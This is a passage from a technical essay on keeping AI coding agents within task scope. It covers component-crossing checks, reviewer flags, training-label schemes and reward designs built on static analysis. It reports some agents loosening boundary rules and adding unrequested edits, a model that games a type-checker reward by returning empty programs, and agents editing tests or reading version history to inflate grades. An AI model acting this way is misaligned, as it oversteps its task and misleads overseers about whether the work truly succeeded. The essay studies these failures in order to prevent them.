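Phoebe, the startup with the rule about its voice service, runs the same Bazel tests for people and agents. A failing test prints the whole chain of dependencies, so the agent can split a library or redirect an import instead of guessing which line to change. Agents sometimes loosen the rule anyway, but a reviewer can see that edit in the build file.

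The setup in Angular Architects' *AI-Assisted Coding* comes closest to a check on scope. The company's demonstration project uses Sheriff, a TypeScript tool that tags folders and restricts which tags may depend on which. A script runs Sheriff and other checks whenever the agent treats its work as finished. If a check fails, the agent gets the error as its next task, up to three times in Cursor.

The project's written rules also require the agent to ask before it moves code into the shared area or opens one business area to another. When the user wanted the check-in area to use airport data from the ticketing area, the agent stopped and asked which of two designs to use. This was a single demonstration by a company that sells workshops on the method. Still, it is sensible for an agent to ask when it is likely to cross a boundary, because the person who wrote the request can say in seconds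 whether the task includes that crossing, and a component map can only be used to guess.

### Messages about component crossings

A boundary rule gives the agent something definite to repair. A crossing doesn't, because the estimate of the task components may be wrong. A message about change B should leave room for that:

```
This change edits catalog. The task seems to involve only orders.
If the fix needs these edits, keep them and explain why.
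Otherwise undo them and rerun the tests.
```

A team could skip the question and have a program undo every edit that the tests don't need. Goel and colleagues tried this on 2,495 patches that had solved their tasks, using only the tests that the agent could see. The program removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved the task. When they asked the agent to audit its own patch, it found only 36% of the unneeded code, but 66% of the code it picked out was unneeded. The audit didn't include a component map, and a list of crossings might help the agent know where to look, although nobody seems to have tested that.

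Giving a general instruction before the work starts takes even less effort. Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible. Across 50 model settings, this cut excess editing by about a third and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Each of their tasks involved only a single function, though, and Goel and colleagues cite a study of whole projects in which such instructions barely helped.

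### Flags for reviewers

A flag needs less precision than a label because the reviewer makes the decision. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 175 had the crossing mark, and 40 of those went beyond the task. If each flag adds five minutes of reading, the team finds one case of overreach for about every 22 minutes of review. That is probably worthwhile for code that handles payments, but perhaps not for an internal prototype.

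Blocking the merge on every crossing would be a mistake, since 135 of the 175 changes would be legitimate. Developers would soon learn to override the block, or to widen every task's estimate until nothing counted as a crossing. Blocking is more reasonable when a change newly breaks an audited rule, because the team has already decided that it doesn't want the dependency. Even then, the note to the reviewer should read "forbidden import", not "outside the task".

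### A labeling scheme for the five changes

Each training label needs a confidence as well as a value, so that the people preparing the data can give doubtful examples less weight or leave them out. A clean result doesn't prove that an agent stayed within its task. In the earlier example, 60 of the 825 changes without a crossing went beyond the task, so labeling all 825 "within the task" would be right 93% of the time, compared with 90% for labeling every change that way without running the check.

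The errors would also be systematic, since nearly all of them would be extra edits close to the fix, like the unrequested `read()` method in the astropy patch. A model trained on these labels would learn that adding unrequested code is acceptable as long as the patch stays in one folder.

A crossing alone doesn't justify the label "beyond the task" either, since 77% of the marked changes in the example stayed within the task. Undoing the edits in the crossed component and rerunning the tests makes the label more precise. Goel and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of the improvement, although their figures are for blocks of code, not whole crossings. Tests alone didn't show a need for about a third of the blocks in developers' own patches. If the same were true of the 135 legitimate crossings, 45 false marks would remain beside the 40 correct ones, a precision of 47%. The stricter check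 against the developer's patch wrongly rejected only 3% of developers' blocks. At that rate, about four false marks would remain and the precision would be 91%.

| Result | Example | Label for task scope | Confidence | Label for the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new break, no crossing | A | None | Overreach only slightly less likely than before | Followed |
| Crossing that the fix doesn't need | B | Beyond the task | About even with tests alone, high if the developer's patch also lacks the behavior | Followed |
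| Crossing that the fix doesn't need, with a new break | C | Beyond the task | As for B | Broken |
| New break, no crossing | D | None | No more evidence about scope than for A | Broken |
| Crossing that the fix needs | E | Within the task, for the edits in the crossed components | Moderate, because the agent may have chosen an unnecessarily wide design | Followed |

The confidences are starting points, and a team should replace them with measurements from its own labeled sample. C gets no extra confidence for its forbidden import, because there is no evidence so far that overreach is more likely when a rule is broken. The label "broken" needs checking too, since people confirmed fewer than half of the commits that Ghimire and Damian's program flagged.

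Labelling each component separately is more useful than giving the whole change one label. Most of C is good work, and a negative label on all of it would teach a model to avoid the correct fix in `orders` along with the edit to `billing`. The undo test also produces a corrected version of the change. B without its edits to `catalog` is change A, and both versions pass the tests. Training on this pair would teach a model to prefer A, which differs from B only in leaving out the unrequested edits.

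Zhu and colleagues tested several ways of learning from examples like these. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to repair planted bugs with as few extra edits as possible, then tested it on types of bug it hadn't seen in training.

| Training method | Repairs that pass the tests | Excess editing | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the smallest known fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
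| Imitating its own smallest passing repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preferring its smallest passing repair to its largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for excess edits | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Training a model to imitate ideal fixes worked almost perfectly on the types of bug used in training but badly on others. Training on preference pairs avoided most of that damage, and reinforcement learning gave the best balance. The trained model also made smaller edits to real Java bugs while fixing about as many (7.0% against 7.4%). Penalizing a model for editing more than necessary can therefore work, at least within one function and when the trainer knows the smallest fix.

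### Training with static checks as a reward

The studies described here trained models on the output of linters and type checkers, but none used boundary rules or component crossings. They show what happens when a model learns to satisfy a static check.

Optimizing for the check alone can produce useless code. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, found in early experiments that a model learned to return empty programs or comments, which contain no defects. They then combined two scores:

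r = α × q + (1 − α) × f,

where q is 1 if the analysis finds no problem and 0 otherwise, f is the share of tests that pass, and α sets the balance between them. Code that doesn't run gets −1. For one set of Python problems, q came from the type checker MyPy:

| Model size and reward | Passes all tests | Passes MyPy | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, tests only | 25% | 17% | 8% |
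| 0.5 billion parameters, MyPy only | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, combined | 31% | 96% | 29% |
| 7 billion parameters, tests only | 67% | 15% | 12% |
| 7 billion parameters, MyPy only | 56% | 94% | 54% |
| 7 billion parameters, combined | 67% | 92% | 62% |

The smallest model gave up almost all working code to satisfy the type checker. A reward for following layer rules would encourage the same behavior, because an empty change breaks none of them.

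Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, trained DiffuCoder, a model that refines a whole program step by step, using only the score from the Python linter Pylint as the reward. It solved 67.1% of the tasks in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 53.9% after training on test results. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the figures were 15.5% and 14.9%, and a second model gained less. The tests were a poor reward because most attempts at hard problems failed all of them and got the same score.

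This probably doesn't carry over to boundary rules. Pylint reports undefined names and unreachable code, which are often why a program fails. The direction of an import has little to do with whether a program works, so a reward for it can't replace the tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, also recommends basing the reward on running the code wherever possible. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a pilot study, tests the code and uses findings from the security linter Bandit only to lower its score.

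Other projects reward restraint more directly. *CROCODIL* (2026) compares the size of the model's edit to a function with the size of the developer's:

R = 1 / (1 + α × D(model) / D(developer)),

where D is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). With α = 1, an edit as large as the developer's earns 0.5, and one with a D nine times as large earns 0.1. Because the developer's edit sets the scale, a model isn't penalized for a large change when the developer's was equally large. A crossing penalty could do something similar by counting only components that the developer's patch didn't edit.

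*CUA-SWE* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which a program checks the requested behavior, the existing behavior and the restrictions on permitted changes, and sets the reward to zero if any check fails. The completed training run used imitation instead, so it doesn't show how an agent would respond to that reward. The design would be too harsh for component crossings, because one wrong estimate of which components the task involves would give a correct fix the same score as no fix.

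### A reward that includes the marks

Suppose a change scores 0 if the task's tests fail and 1 if they pass. The program then subtracts 0.2 from a passing change for a new rule break and 0.1 for a crossing that the undo test showed to be unnecessary. A and E score 1, B scores 0.9, D 0.8 and C 0.7. The weights are only an illustration, but a working fix should always score above a failed one, and a clean result should earn no bonus, so that an agent can't raise its score by making no changes.

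Zhu and colleagues let an overly large repair score below a failed one, which was defensible because they knew the smallest fix. Their other experiments suggest caution about coarse penalties, and a component is a far coarser unit than anything they tried. When they added a measure of code complexity to the penalty on edit size, excess editing rose from 0.050 to 0.151.

Their method scores 16 attempts at the same task and compares each score with the group's average, which makes some false marks harmless. If every working solution has to edit `common`, they all lose the same 0.1, so none gains an advantage. A false mark still does harm when a worse design avoids it. Suppose the program skipped the undo test and penalized every crossing in E. An attempt that updated all the old calls to `round_money` would score 0.9. If an attempt that added a second, nearly identical function to `common`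 also passed the tests, it would score 1, and the agent would learn to duplicate code.

Penalties for rule breaks have a different weakness: they would rarely apply. Ghimire and Damian measured a rule-break rate of 0.29% for agent-assisted commits. At that rate, at most about one in 20 groups of 16 attempts would contain a rule break, and the penalty would have no effect in the others. The rate may be higher before review. Choosing tasks that tempt an agent to cross a boundary, as D's price helper does, could make the penalty apply more often.

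The agent must also not be able to change how the program scores it. Before *LEGO-RL* (2026) added defenses, agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and read the project's version history in 4.6% to 20.5%. The training system now undoes edits to tests before grading and hides the history while the agent works. Boundary rules, exceptions and the component map need the same protection. So does the developer's patch if it supplies the task components, because an agent that finds it in the history can copy both the answer and its scope.

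Even with these precautions, a fall in the number of marks during training may mean that the agent is making fewer unrequested edits, or that it has moved them into `orders`, where a crossing check can't detect them. To tell which happened, someone has to read a sample of the unmarked changes from before and after training alongside the task text.
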